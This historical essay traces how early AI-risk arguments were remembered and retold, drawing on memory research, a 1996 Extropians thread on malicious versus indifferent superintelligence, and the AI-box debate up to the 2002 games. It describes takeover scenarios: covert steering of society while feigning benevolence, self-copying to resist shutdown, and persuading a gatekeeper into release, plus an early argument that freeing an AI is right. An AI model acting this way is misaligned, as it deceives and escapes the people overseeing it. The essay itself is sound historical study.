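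Bartlett published examples rather than statistics, and he gave people fairly loose instructions. Alan Gauld and Geoffrey Stephenson showed in 1967 that people made fewer errors recalling the same story when told to be strictly accurate. Some of the distortion Bartlett found therefore came from people trying to tell a good story. That is still relevant here, because people who write popular books and blog posts are often trying to do the same.

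Mehdi Moussaïd, Henry Brighton and Wolfgang Gaissmaier (2015) ran a modern retelling experiment about a risk. The first person in each chain of ten read articles on the benefits and harms of triclosan, an antibacterial chemical, then discussed it with the second person, who discussed it with the third, and so on. The messages became shorter and less accurate, and different chains ended up with different facts. People's own opinions shaped which facts they passed on, so an alarmed person tended to pass on alarm even after most of the evidence had dropped out of the messages.

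A qualification such as "if the machine has only one goal" is easy to lose when an argument is retold repeatedly. Suppose each person who retells the argument has an 80% chance of keeping the qualification. It then has about a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of surviving five retellings. If the argument depends on three qualifications, and people keep or drop each one independently, the chance that all three survive is only about 3.5%. Nobody has measured how often people keep qualifications when they retell arguments about AI. The calculation only shows that a qualification can disappear even if everyone who retells the argument is fairly careful.

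### What groups remember

The French sociologist Maurice Halbwachs argued in 1925 that people rely on their families, religions and other groups to remember the past. Members remind each other of what the group considers important and rarely mention the rest. Researchers now use the term "collective memory" in several ways. It can mean public symbols such as war memorials, but *Collective minds*, a review of experiments on social networks, defines it as the convergence of memories among members of a community.

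Conversation can make people forget the same things. Alexandru Cuc, Jonathan Koppel and William Hirst (2007) had pairs of people learn material in several categories. One person then recalled part of one category aloud while the other listened. Later, both had more trouble remembering the rest of that category than categories nobody had mentioned. Similarly, if people who discuss an old argument always bring up its most vivid example, its premises might become harder for them to remember than a different argument from the same year.

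The underlying effect, in which recalling one thing weakens related memories, does not appear in every experiment. Christopher Rowland, Lauren Bates and Edward DeLosh tried to reproduce it in 2014 and found little sign of it. Kou Murayama and colleagues pooled many experiments that same year and concluded that the effect was real but depended on how experimenters tested memory. The review *Memory's Malleability* reports that such effects on memory can pass from one conversation to the next and grow stronger as they spread.

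In *Mnemonic convergence in social networks* (2016), Alin Coman and colleagues had members of ten-person communities study the same information, write down what they remembered, and chat online with three other members, one at a time. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Psychology* reports that the members' memories were more alike afterwards, and converged more when the conversations linked the whole community than when people mostly talked within small subgroups.

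A follow-up, *Bridge ties bind collective memories* (2019), tested whether the order of the conversations mattered. Convergence rose by 0.22 in communities whose members talked across subgroups first, and by 0.18 in those that started within subgroups. With only 12 communities, the result just missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.052), so it needs repeating. The earlier finding that conversation makes memories more alike has stronger support.

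This makes it harder to tell how many independent witnesses there are. If five people who have spent 20 years on the same forums all remember that a certain person invented an argument, they may be repeating one memory they have come to share. Someone who left the community in 1998 and has not discussed the matter since could be a more useful witness than another regular.

Communities also pay less attention to things over time. The Egyptologist Jan Assmann distinguished communicative memory, which people keep alive by talking, from cultural memory, which depends on books and other records. In a simple mathematical model of the two, *u* is the attention that something receives because people are talking about it and *v* is the attention it receives because of records. Talk fades at a rate *p* and turns into records at a rate *r*, while attention from records fades at a slower rate *q*. If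 all the attention at the start, *N*, comes from talk, the total after *t* years is

*S*(*t*) = *N* / (*p* + *r* − *q*) × [(*p* − *q*) × exp(−(*p* + *r*)*t*) + *r* × exp(−*qt*)],

where exp(*x*) means *e* to the power *x*. With *N* = 1, *p* = 0.25, *r* = 0.1 and *q* = 0.005, attention falls to 0.41 after five years and 0.30 after ten, but is still 0.26 after twenty.

The formula fits citations of physics papers and patents better than two older formulas do, and it also fits the online popularity of songs, films and athletes. The period in which talk dominates lasts about five to ten years for songs, films and papers, and 15 to 30 years for athletes. There are no such figures for arguments on mailing lists. If they are more like athletes than songs, talk about the arguments of the 1990s is giving way about now to what the people who remember them wrote down. The formula describes how much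 attention something gets, not whether people remember it correctly.

### How citations go wrong

Many writers don't look up their sources, although being able to do so should make written histories more reliable than conversation. Mikhail Simkin and Vwani Roychowdhury (2003) inferred this from misprints in citations. Authors had cited one well-known physics paper about 4,300 times, and 196 of the references contained a misprint. But there were only 45 different misprints, and one of them occurred 78 times, so authors must have been copying references from each other. Simkin and Roychowdhury estimated that only about a fifth of people who cite a paper have read it. Their estimate may be too low, because someone can read a paper and still copy the reference.

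If each writer in the earlier calculation has a 20% chance of going back to the original instead of the previous retelling, the qualification is present after five retellings about 50% of the time, up from 33%. This still assumes that writers keep the qualification with probability 0.8 if it is in the version they read. In longer chains the figure levels off at 44% instead of falling towards zero. People can only go back to the original mailing list posts if they can find them, and for many years search engines did not show the Extropians archive at all.

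Citations can also make a weak claim look well established. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009), the neurologist Steven Greenberg traced one medical belief through 242 papers and 675 citations. The belief was that beta amyloid, a protein found in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease, also damages the muscles of people with inclusion body myositis. Greenberg found that authors neglected papers that weakened the belief, cited papers that had no data on it, and cited hypotheses as if they were established facts. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes the same pattern among surgeons who remove tumours that have spread to the lungs. They cited each other heavily but cited an article questioning the operation only twice.

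A much larger study, *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* (Puy, Linga and colleagues, November 2025), examined 3,693 documents connected with the familiar claims that irrigation produces 40% of the world's crops and takes 70% of the fresh water people withdraw. Only about 1.5% of the documents cited as support contained original data. At least six citations for the 40% figure were to a United Nations report that does not contain it. The earliest source with data for that figure estimated how much of the world's grain would have to come from irrigated land in 2000, and only one later document cited it.

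Puy and colleagues also found that an uncertain claim became definite in 9% of citation paths, while a definite claim became uncertain in about 8%. So a retelling can remove doubt, but it can also add doubt that the original author did not have.

The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1968 that famous scientists get more credit than unknown ones for similar work. Some newer evidence supports this. *Selective citation in scientific literature on the human health effects* examined research on bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, and found that authors were more likely to cite work by people who already had many citations. The size of this effect is uncertain because a few very popular papers had a large influence on the results.

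People can also credit the wrong source for an idea. According to *Selective citation in the literature on swimming in chlorinated water*, researchers generally treat a 2003 paper as the first to link chlorinated pools with childhood asthma. A 2002 paper reported some of the same research but did not explicitly mention asthma, and it received less than half the share of possible citations. Crediting the 2003 paper is defensible, since it was the first to state the link explicitly. Arguments about who first described a dangerous AI run into the same difficulty, because one person may have had most of the idea before someone else put it in a form that people recognize.

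### Interviews and documents

Historians of recent science can often ask scientists what happened, but the answers may contradict letters or notebooks. Lillian Hoddeson, a historian of physics, discussed this problem in her 2006 essay *The Conflict of Memories and Documents*. Historians need both kinds of evidence, because a document can correct a date or remind someone of a forgotten episode, while the person may be able to explain a joke, a private disagreement or a decision that nobody wrote down.

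It helps to ask for a recollection before showing the person any documents, and to record what they said at each stage. Otherwise the person may absorb a document into their memory without realizing it, and the historian will then count one piece of evidence as two. The same thing can happen with a person's own earlier retellings. When Baker questioned Dean about the September meeting, Dean first referred to the statement he had given a few days before, then repeated almost the same account.

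For most claims about the mailing lists, a dated message should count for more than a later memory. The main exception is why someone changed their mind, which the messages seldom explain. For that, a recollection from 2002 about events in 2001 is generally better evidence than one from 2022, though the 9/11 results suggest that much of the forgetting happens within the first year.

### How far this applies to experts

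Most of these experiments tested people on things they had little reason to care about. People who spent years arguing about superintelligence knew the subject well and had often written their views down. Wood (1982), in *The retrieval of attitude relevant information from memory*, noted that people tend to remember their past attitudes as similar to their present ones. Wood also found that people who could recall more of their own knowledge and experience were harder to persuade. Experts may therefore change their minds less often than the students in the busing experiment, and they also have opponents who point out their mistakes.

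On the other hand, the experts have told their stories many more times, over decades, and some have reputations that depend on having been early or right. In those respects they are more like John Dean than like students in a laboratory.

Experts also simplify on purpose. Someone who leaves a premise out of a magazine interview may remember it but think readers would not want it. So a difference between the original message and a retelling does not prove that anyone's memory failed. The experiments are a fair guide to which errors to look for, but not to how common those errors are among experts.

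### Four predictions

The research suggests four predictions about the retellings of AI risk arguments. The six cases can show whether errors lean in the predicted direction, but not how often retellings go wrong, because in all six people disagree or the record seems to differ from the usual story.

1. People will remember their past views as closer to their present ones. The clearest test is Yudkowsky's change of mind about whether to build a superintelligence as fast as possible. Because he describes it as a change, Ross's theory would lead us to expect the opposite error, with his earlier views sounding more foolish than they were. An account that matches the old messages in both directions would count against both ideas.

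2. Credit will move to people who are already famous. This is testable only where a less famous person's earlier statement survives, since famous people often did have the idea first. The paperclip maximizer is a good test because both of the usual candidates, Bostrom and Yudkowsky, are well known, and credit might move from either one to the other or to both from somebody else.

3. The vivid example will outlive its premises. Hibbard's smiling faces should be easier to find in later accounts than the reasons he and Yudkowsky gave for disagreeing about them. Vividness may not be enough, though. Dean forgot Nixon's striking compliment about "putting your fingers in the leaks" but remembered his own phrase about a cancer, which he had rehearsed. If repetition matters more, dull phrases that people kept using should survive too.

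4. A long dispute will shrink to one founding moment. Later accounts of the AI box should concentrate on Yudkowsky's experiments and say little about the years of argument before them. The prediction fails if ordinary retellings, and not only specialist histories, regularly mention the earlier discussion.

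## The 1996 thread on whether a superintelligence would destroy humanity

A month after the Extropians list's public archive opened, members spent about two weeks arguing over whether advanced AI would kill everyone. Many of their messages survive under the subject line "Thinking about the future...", and they contain two arguments for expecting disaster. Nick Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, argued that a malicious superintelligence could probably destroy humanity. Dan Clemmensen replied that it would not need to be malicious, because a machine with no interest in preserving people would probably destroy them while doing something else.

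### Values or police

David Musick started the discussion by predicting that technology would produce life forms far more capable than humans, and that existing life would have little chance against them. This did not disturb him, and he remarked that people are all for the survival of the fittest "when we're the fittest". Peter Voss (1996) quoted these lines in *Controlling AI* on 25 August and answered, "I'll die trying!" Voss wanted major advances in philosophy, ethics and psychology before AI outsmarted people, so that its designers would know what purposes to give it.

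Anders Sandberg doubted that this would work, because a flexible AI would probably change whatever goals it started with. He preferred to develop AI as an extension of human minds, so that people would enter the new world as an old but vital part of it, like the brainstem. Another subscriber, whose name is missing from *controlling AI* (1996), suggested designing AIs to depend on humans from the start. Max More sided with Voss and said he would encourage researchers to build in values that made AIs less likely to "destroy humans or disregard our interests". He worried about a period when AIs had no robot bodies but ran on the computer networks that people relied on, which would give the AIs great power to extort.

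Robin Hanson thought this put too much weight on values. He wrote that the United States is usually at peace with Mexico, but that this has little to do with how much Americans value Mexican lives. He argued that military strength, laws and mutual need keep the peace, and would also keep it with AIs that owned property and had allies. When Bostrom asked whether this meant that society determines people's values, Hanson said no, he meant that deterrence works on agents with all sorts of values.

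Bostrom then restated the idea in his own words, saying that a somewhat malicious AI would leave humans alone because harming them was illegal, and "The police would come and get it." Hanson accepted this and added that in the worst case "we would hunt it down and kill it", and perhaps all its kin. Four days later Bostrom reported that Hanson had said "the police would hunt it down if it misbehaved", combining his own paraphrase with Hanson's phrase. The error is harmless because Hanson had agreed with the paraphrase, but it appeared within a week even though both men could look up the original messages.

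### Malice and indifference

In the same message, on 3 September, Bostrom explained why he thought the police might fail. He granted that people could switch off a moderately clever AI in a laboratory. But list members used ">AI" to mean something far beyond human ability, and he imagined a machine a million times faster than a human brain. Such a machine might find patterns in human society that people mistook for coincidence. It could then steer society through suggestions that all seemed reasonable, while appearing to care about everyone's welfare. The closer humanity already was to some disaster, such as an escaped virus or growing hatred between China and the United States, the less steering the machine would need to do. He concluded that a malicious superintelligence, if it were the only one in the world, could probably annihilate humanity "within decades".

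Clemmensen answered five hours later. He argued that an AI could add to its own computing capacity, use the extra intelligence to find further improvements, and so on, so if it wanted to destroy humanity it would need "weeks, not decades". He added that an AI without "the active preservation of humanity" as a goal was "likely to destroy humanity as a side effect".

He had said so before. On 30 August a subscriber had asked why AIs would want to destroy people. The questioner's name is missing from the archive, but it was probably Nadia Reed Raven St Crow, who later mentioned having asked about the needs of AIs. Clemmensen replied that a superintelligence might not want to destroy humanity. It might decide to think faster by gathering all the mass in the solar system, most of it from the Sun, and turning it into computers. He wrote that this was "likely to be unhealthy for the humans".

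At that point Clemmensen was assuming that the machine's basic motive would be to become more intelligent, because its creators would probably share that motive. The next day he gave a better reason, writing that even if a superintelligence had other goals, most of them would be easier to achieve with more intelligence, so increasing its intelligence was "likely to be an intermediate goal". This makes the argument much more general, because it no longer depends much on the machine's ultimate goals.

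The two arguments differ at almost every step:

| | Bostrom's malice argument | Clemmensen's indifference argument |
|---|---|---|
| How the machine becomes powerful | It thinks far faster than people and has no rivals | It repeatedly improves itself |
| What it wants | To harm humanity | Almost anything that more computing capacity would help with |
| Why people die | It steers society into a war, an epidemic or some other disaster | It uses up the things people need to live |
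| How long this takes | Decades | Weeks |
| What would make it safe | Having no wish to harm people | Having a goal of preserving people |

The last row matters most. Suppose, for illustration, that of 100 goals a superintelligence might have, one is to harm people, five include protecting them, and 94 have nothing to do with them. Bostrom's argument applies only to the goal of harming people, while Clemmensen's also applies to any of the 94 unrelated goals that give the machine a use for resources people need. Designing the machine without malice would therefore answer Bostrom's argument but hardly address Clemmensen's.

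Designers do not pick goals at random, and More and Voss wanted them to pick protective ones. The indifference argument therefore leads to the question of whether anyone can give a machine such a goal and be sure that it lasts. Sandberg had already said that this might be hard.

Some members noticed the difference between the two arguments straight away. St Crow could not see why an AI would be malicious, since it could copy itself endlessly and so would hardly fear death, and its needs would be nothing like a predator's. But St Crow could "easily see" the side-effect scenario, and compared it to people paving over a forest to build a city.

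On 4 September Bostrom took up the other half of Clemmensen's message, using self-improvement to argue that one AI might get far ahead of all others, and credited the idea to Clemmensen. He then listed three ways the first superintelligence might turn out "bad": an accident or misprogramming, a bad group of builders, or the discovery that killing humans really is for the best, in which case he wondered whether perhaps we should let it happen. The AIs in his message want to get rid of "the human pest", although the misprogramming case could have led him to an AI that was merely indifferent. This suggests that Bostrom had read the indifference argument by September 1996 but had not yet adopted it.

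### Would people be worth keeping?

The best objections to Clemmensen came from a subscriber named Eric Watt Forste. In *Thinking about the future*, Forste (1996) agreed that a superintelligence could destroy civilization if this was its main project, but doubted that it would stay the main project for long. He thought a superintelligence would probably have many projects, most of which would go better with human cooperation. These would restrain a destructive project, much as the desire for money or sex usually keeps bloodlust in check. He worried that he was "being an ostrich" and asked for solid counterarguments.

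Earlier that evening Forste had recommended the later works of the economist Friedrich Hayek as a source of reasons for a superintelligence to be "cooperative rather than indifferent". Hayek argued that useful knowledge about local conditions is scattered among millions of people, and that market prices let people use it without anyone collecting it. A superintelligence would need this knowledge, as well as eyes and hands. Forste thought it would do better to trade with five billion people, who already had all three, than to waste resources building replacements.

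Clemmensen agreed that people would be useful, but only for a few weeks. If he were part of the first superintelligence, he would take control of a large amount of money and solve the remaining problems of nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom. He would then order parts from machine-tool manufacturers, hire people to assemble the first such machines, and let the machines copy themselves. After that he would have more sensors and tools than all of humanity. The superintelligence could work out most human knowledge for itself and get much of the rest from people who agreed to have their minds copied into computers. Clemmensen answered Forste's point about competing projects by saying that he could think of many goals for which a machine would want the largest possible computing capacity. If a machine had several such goals, they would not conflict and so would not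 restrain it.

A machine whose utility function gives no weight to people spares them only while their help is worth more to it than the resources they use. Forste expected that help to stay valuable, while Clemmensen expected its value to fall almost to zero. They therefore disagreed mainly about how quickly a superintelligence could replace human workers, and less about what it would want. Even if Forste was right, people would be safe only as long as replacements could not do their work with fewer resources.

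### Clemmensen's case for hurrying

Clemmensen still wanted a superintelligence built soon. In *Paths to the Singularity*, an essay last updated that April, Clemmensen (1996) wrote that the coming entity could end all human life, and he described it turning the Sun into a neutron star to make a faster computer. But he thought people should not concern themselves with such outcomes. He reasoned that if the entity was bad, delay would probably be futile, and if it was good, people it could have saved would die during the delay. He also thought it was futile to try to design a good one, because somebody else would build a superintelligence first or the attempt would make no difference.

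The reasoning is valid only if people cannot affect which kind of superintelligence they get. About 50 million of the world's 5.8 billion people died each year in the 1990s. Suppose a good superintelligence would have prevented all those deaths and a bad one would have killed everybody. A year's delay would then have saved lives overall if it raised the chance of a good one by more than about 0.9 percentage points (50 million divided by 5.8 billion). This counts only people alive at the time, and counting future generations would justify a longer delay.

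By September Clemmensen's position had shifted a little. He was still trying to work out how transhumanists could help a superintelligence develop a morality that included preserving people, although he had called such efforts futile. He admitted that he had no practical argument for why the superintelligence should do this, and hoped it would discover "a compelling reason to be nice to humanity". A week later Hanson questioned a similar assumption, Clemmensen's suggestion that superintelligences around different stars might all reach the same "super-logical conclusion" that interstellar travel was uneconomical. Hanson pointed out that what is economical depends on the decision-maker's preferences. The same applies to kindness, since a machine could be extremely intelligent and still have no preference that would make it kind.

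In January 2002 Clemmensen told SL4 that his essay was lost, and the writer Damien Broderick, who had kept a copy, reposted it the same day. Clemmensen also recalled that in 1996 he had thought new computer peripherals were needed, but had soon changed his mind. But in the recovered text he wrote that existing hardware was probably good enough and that new software was needed. He may have been remembering an earlier draft. If not, he exaggerated how much his view had changed, as Ross's theory would predict.

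### The dispute over speed

Hanson replied briefly to Bostrom on 3 September. He conceded that people would be at the mercy of "one mean super-AI" if the rest of the world were far behind it, as they would be if one person controlled any vastly superior technology. But he didn't expect this to happen, because he thought no AI would be very far ahead of the others, so AIs could police each other.

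Bostrom saw a weakness in the idea that later AIs would restrain the first. If they were copies or descendants of it, they might inherit its values and so have no reason to restrain it. Even a thousand AIs that keep the peace among themselves may all disregard people. Slow growth would give people more time to notice a problem and respond, but it would not by itself make the AIs care about people.

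The argument about speed continued later in September under the subject line "Darwinian Extropy". Sandberg complained that people kept imagining a workstation at MIT that "during the night transcends" and takes over the world. He expected a succession of gradually better minds, from which people would learn about the dangers. Hanson compared a self-improving machine to the world economy. People understand the basics of an economy and can improve it, he argued, but good changes are hard to find and each usually helps only a little. He accused Clemmensen of imagining a long series of easy "big wins".

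Clemmensen accepted the description. Computers had been doubling in capability every 18 months for about 30 years, and engineers understood them much better than anybody understood an economy. A machine made of hardware and software could redesign itself, while nobody could redesign the human brain because nobody knew how it worked.

Hanson expected the doubling to continue but doubted that it depended much on how clever the researchers were. If cleverness mattered that much, he argued, computer companies would hire far more researchers and pay a higher premium for the brightest. He thought good ideas were plentiful and most of the cost lay in the "grunge work" of trying them out. He added that groups that built tools to improve their own tools already existed and had done poorly. He expected artificial minds to bring "just a faster growth rate".

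Hanson drew his evidence from human researchers, who differ from one another much less than a superintelligence would differ from any of them. Clemmensen relied on a trend that human engineers had produced, which could not show what would happen once machines took over the engineering. He expected a superintelligence within ten years, but none had appeared by the end of 2006.

The list was still divided in September 1998, when members discussed Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay on the Singularity. Hal Finney suggested that problem-solving ability might grow in step with total computing power, which could eventually exceed that of all human brains by a factor of billions. Hanson answered that even then, this ability might double only every two years, and he wasn't sure that was fast enough for what Vinge described. John Clark asked what would happen if machines made small discoveries at an astronomically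 higher rate. Hanson agreed that progress would be faster, but said the question was how much faster. By then he was attributing the idea of a few "big wins" to Yudkowsky.

Vinge's *Technological Singularity* had predicted an "intellectual runaway", probably faster than any earlier technical revolution. When he joined the 1998 discussion, he still thought a very rapid takeoff was the most likely outcome. He thought the second most likely was that no Singularity would happen, because people might never learn to manage the complexity of software. Hanson gave up trying to get a more precise claim from him.

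Hanson, who later chose the 15 posts for publication, was one of the main participants in the argument. He had tried to keep the discussion to Vinge's ideas, so he set aside an analysis by Bostrom and told the list that he should probably stop answering Yudkowsky. *Singularity Analysis*, which Yudkowsky began as a response to the discussion, represents his side better. The two took up the question again in 2008, in the blog exchange collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

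Mindplex's *An extropian festival* says that AI enthusiasts, "including Yudkowsky himself", used to argue on the Extropians list for a fast AI explosion. This is true, but it names the famous participant and leaves out Clemmensen, who made the case in 1996, and Hanson, who contested it.

### Versions older than the lists

Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), a timeline of early ideas, stops at 1993, so it omits the 1996 thread. But it helps show which parts of Clemmensen's argument were already old.

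The idea that machines might replace humanity goes back at least to Samuel Butler in 1863. Butler expected machines to improve gradually until they became our superiors, and he wanted them all destroyed. His argument is closer to Musick's survival of the fittest than to the indifference argument, because Butler's machines win a competition.

I. J. Good came closer in a 1959 account of the intelligence explosion. He wrote that it would end in utopia or extermination, depending on how the machines handled things, and he thought it important to give them "the aim of serving human beings". In 1970 he explained why people could not simply turn off the power: the machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and later replace them with robots. Good had already described rapid self-improvement, manipulation and the need for a protective goal, but the passages in the timeline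 do not explain why a machine without that goal would harm anyone.

Fiction supplied part of the explanation. In Thomas J. Ryan's 1977 novel *The Adolescence of P-1*, a self-improving program starts to seek resources and protect itself as a means to its other ends. Hans Moravec's *The Age of Robots* described intelligent machinery spreading until "coarse physical nature" had become "fine-grained purposeful thought". Clemmensen's solar-system computer is much the same idea, but Moravec suggested the machines might be humanity's "worthy successor", while Clemmensen pointed out what would happen to the people.

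Muehlhauser's timeline omits an article that anticipated much of the thread. Peter Turney, a machine-learning researcher, published *Controlling Super-Intelligent Machines* (1991) in the magazine of Canada's AI association. He noted that people might approve of a machine's goals but not its methods, and that the machine might be too complex for anyone to design its goals. He also considered killing disobedient machines, which was Hanson's plan five years later. But Turney wrote that a machine could defend itself by copying its software elsewhere, and that asking such machines to monitor each other would be like trusting wolves to keep one another from attacking sheep.

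It is harder to tell whether Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, made the argument first. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* reports that Minsky once suggested that a program built to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, might take over all the Earth's resources to build more computers. This is an example of the indifference argument, but the textbook gives no date, so he could have suggested it before or after 1996. Muehlhauser's timeline omits the suggestion and cites Minsky only for his 1984 afterword to a story by Vinge. It lists the afterword with works about machines that carry out instructions in ways nobody wanted. Without a dated record, the Riemann example is not evidence that Minsky was first.

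By 31 August 1996, Clemmensen had put the main steps together in the thread: rapid self-improvement, intelligence as an intermediate goal, the conversion of resources, and the destruction of humanity as a side effect. These are the earliest surviving messages known to combine all four, though someone may have done so earlier, in the private period. Clemmensen presented the point as his own belief and cited nobody. He might have worked it out alone or been repeating something the list's older members had all heard before.

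### What happened to the argument

List members kept restating the argument without settling it. In November 1996 Musick, in *Transforming Ourselves*, considered whether advanced beings would come to see humans as "useless and entropic" and destroy them. He also passed on Forste's suggestion that such beings might use people as we use calculators. In January 2001 Spike Jones hoped that a superintelligent AI would love us, and reasoned that it need not be our enemy because silicon and carbon minds would have different diets and habitats. Eugene Leitl replied that both had the same diet, "energy and atoms".

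Yudkowsky gave the argument its best-known wording in a 2008 book chapter, where he wrote that an AI could neither hate you nor love you and still have another use for your atoms. Bostrom made the argument central to *Superintelligence* in 2014. In one of his examples, a machine turns the solar system into computers to settle the Riemann hypothesis. This example combines the Minsky story with Clemmensen's 1996 scenario. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the argument again for general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

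Bostrom credited the reasoning about intermediate goals to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who published papers on it in 2007 and 2008. Clemmensen had stated the central point in 1996, in a discussion that Bostrom took part in. Bostrom may have forgotten the message or never read it. He may also have remembered it but preferred to cite Omohundro, who had worked the idea out in detail, while Clemmensen had given it two sentences in an email.

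*The Misfit Prodigy*, a 2025 profile, says that Bostrom was studying existential risks "as early as 2001", but in 1996 he was already arguing about whether a superintelligence would annihilate humanity. Tabarrok (2023), in *A Double Feature on The Extropians*, described reading the archive and being "constantly surprised" by how much of the modern debate was already there in 1996.

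## The AI-box argument from 1996 to the experiments of 2002

On 30 December 1996, four months after the Extropians argued over whether a superintelligence would destroy humanity, a programmer on the list suggested a precaution. Crocker (1996), in *Goal-based AI*, wrote that he did not mind if a machine concluded that it should kill him, as long as its hardware could not act on the conclusion "until it can convince me to trust it". People now call this an AI box, in which an AI can do nothing but talk to a human gatekeeper.

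Yudkowsky, then 17, answered the next day that a superintelligence would know exactly what to say to get out. He still argued this in 2002, when he played the AI in two games to prove it. But in 1996 he concluded from it that people should build ethical superintelligences and release them.

### "Let 'em loose"

The argument started in a thread about humour. Crocker wanted to hard-wire robots not to kill him, and to leave the wires in place unless "solid reason" convinced him to cut them. Yudkowsky asked whether this meant fixing one goal at a permanently high value, and doubted that it would work. He argued that many ordinary lines of thought would lead a machine to question the goal of protecting humans. Blocking all of them might cripple the machine, while blocking some might leave "islands" of protective goals in "a sea of resentment". He added that evolution had not fixed human goals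 either, since some people choose celibacy.

Crocker replied that evolution was stupid and that designers could do better. He called himself an "ordinary grunt programmer" with no expertise in goal-based systems, and proposed to leave the machine's goals alone and restrict what it could do. Yudkowsky accused him of changing his position, although the earlier messages were only days old and both men could reread them. Crocker denied it, arguing that he had asked for a machine that was hard-wired not to kill him and that this was another way to get one.

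Yudkowsky objected that if any words could persuade a human to open the box, a superintelligence would find them. He also argued that a superintelligence with a screen might influence people in ways they did not know about. A text-only teletype would probably solve the problem with the screen, but not the problem of persuasion. He added that people might be less likely to release a friendly machine than an evil one, "because the evil one could lie". His advice was to "program 'em right, give 'em ethics instead of emotion, and let 'em loose".

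Crocker wrote that if a robot could convince him with a valid argument that it was safe, then it was safe. This does not follow, because a valid argument can have false premises, and a gatekeeper would have to rely on the machine for many of the premises. Crocker conceded that a malevolent machine might well persuade a "not-too-critical scientist" to release it, and he was not sure anyone could do much about that, but he still intended to use boxes.

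In his last message on the subject that day, Yudkowsky wrote that humans, himself included, are easily fooled. He argued that an honest superintelligence would probably stay in the box forever, while a malevolent one would do whatever it took to leave, so Crocker's procedure would "free malevolent intelligences while locking up the only beings capable of saving us".

Suppose people box 100 superintelligences, half honest and half malevolent, and 20% of the honest ones and 90% of the malevolent ones get out. Then 55 are free, and 45 of those, or 82%, are malevolent. A machine's release would be a sign that it was dangerous, which is the opposite of what Crocker intended. But if people had opened every box, all 50 malevolent machines would be free instead of 45. The premise therefore shows that a box is a bad test of a machine's character, but not that people would be safer without one.

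To reach his conclusion, Yudkowsky also had to believe that people badly needed help from superintelligences and that good programming would make nearly all of these machines honest. If 99 of the 100 machines were honest, opening the boxes would free about 79 more honest ones and raise the malevolent one's chance of escaping only from 90% to 100%.

Eric Watt Forste, who had argued in September that a superintelligence would find people useful, challenged the second belief, objecting that nobody had adequately explained the difference between ethics and emotion. Yudkowsky answered that he had already written several posts and a web page about it, and that repeating himself would not help. By 2004 Yudkowsky considered his earlier belief in the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences a mistake.

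Vinge's 1993 essay had already stated the thread's premise that confinement was impractical. The essay argued that a mind that thought a million times faster than its masters could, over the years, give them helpful advice that would incidentally set it free. Yudkowsky did not cite Vinge in these messages, perhaps because he thought the point too obvious to need a source.

### The argument from 1998 to 2000

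Two years later, Brian Atkins, who later planned the Singularity Institute with Yudkowsky, asked whether the list had ever discussed how to contain an AI. Atkins imagined a company that built a "slave" superintelligence to defeat its rivals. The company would keep the machine in a secure room with no outside connections and impose strict rules on everyone who dealt with it. He thought this should work, barring "some kind of silly plot device". Billy Brown replied a little over an hour later that Yudkowsky's latest post gave an excellent list of reasons not to rely on this plan.

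The subject came up again in December 1999, after Jeff Nordahl asked why anybody would want to create an AI. Yudkowsky answered that something substantially smarter than humans would end human history "before it gets ugly", for example before a war fought with nanotechnology. Another member, Ken Clements, reported that he and some others had tried to think of ways to stop a runaway AI and had found a way around every one.

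Yudkowsky told Clements that the problem looks worse the smarter you are. He imagined guarding an AI on an isolated computer that could only display text. The AI had 16 times a human's processing power and was about four times as smart as he was. If he began absolutely determined to keep it in, it might be "a fair fight", but he would eventually lose unless he smashed the computer. He would have no chance against a full superintelligence. He added that in real life he would let the AI out immediately "because I'm its friend", and that this was "the correct thing to do".

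He gave two reasons why a gatekeeper might open the box. The AI might overpower the gatekeeper's judgement, or the gatekeeper might judge, correctly, that the AI ought to be free. The release would be likely to end in disaster in the first case and would be a good decision in the second, but an outsider who learned only that the box was open could not tell which had happened.

By October 2000 Dan Fabulich, another member, was using the premise without Yudkowsky's conclusion. James Rogers had suggested strict limits on an AI's computing resources until other safeguards were ready. Rogers thought that even a limited AI could earn enough money to start moving people off the Earth, and he wanted to be a very safe distance away before anybody removed the limits. Fabulich replied that an AI much smarter than its keepers could convince them to release it. Its owners could cut off all communication,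 he argued, but then they would have "a giant space heater". He also thought that a liberal democracy would find it hard to keep such a prisoner permanently, but he did not suggest that releasing the AI would be right.

### The two games of 2002

Nathan Russell, a computer science student at the University at Buffalo, doubted that any persuasion could make him let an AI out. According to Advent Calendar of Curiosities' *The AI-box experiment* (2017), Yudkowsky then offered to play the AI, with $10 for Russell if he kept it in the box. They played in March 2002. In July Yudkowsky played David McFadzean, who ran the Extropians list. The stake was $20, according to the web page *AI-Box Experiment*.

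In *AI-Box Experiments*, Yudkowsky (2002) announced both games to the Extropians on 6 July with an imaginary conversation. One speaker says he cannot imagine anything that even a transhuman AI (one more intelligent than any human) could say to change his mind, since "I can always just say no". The other offers to play the AI so that he can find out.

The announcement linked to a suggested protocol. *AI-box experiment*, a mocking article on a sceptics' wiki, quotes part of it, and Yudkowsky explained other parts on the list:

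- The players talk privately by text. The gatekeeper has to listen for two hours and can then stop.
- The AI player may not offer or threaten anything in the real world, apart from the agreed stake.
- The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper voluntarily decides to release the AI. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing certain words does not count.
- The gatekeeper has the final say on whether a move breaks the rules.
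- Afterwards the players publish the result but not the conversation.

Yudkowsky wrote the protocol after playing both games, so it may be tidier than the rules Russell agreed to in March.

Both gatekeepers let Yudkowsky out. Russell reported his result to SL4 on 8 March in a digitally signed message: "I decided to let Eliezer out." McFadzean reported his on 5 July. Yudkowsky later said that McFadzean's game had lasted about four hours, so McFadzean seems to have kept listening for two hours longer than he had to.

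Some Extropians thought the idea was misconceived. Michael Wiik called the protocol ridiculous and asked what the experiment would prove. Yudkowsky replied that people kept promising to confine an AI until it convinced them it was Friendly, which was roughly Crocker's plan from 1996. He said that when he warned these people that the AI could break down their resistance, they said they could not imagine how, and that the point of the experiment was "to show that they are wrong".

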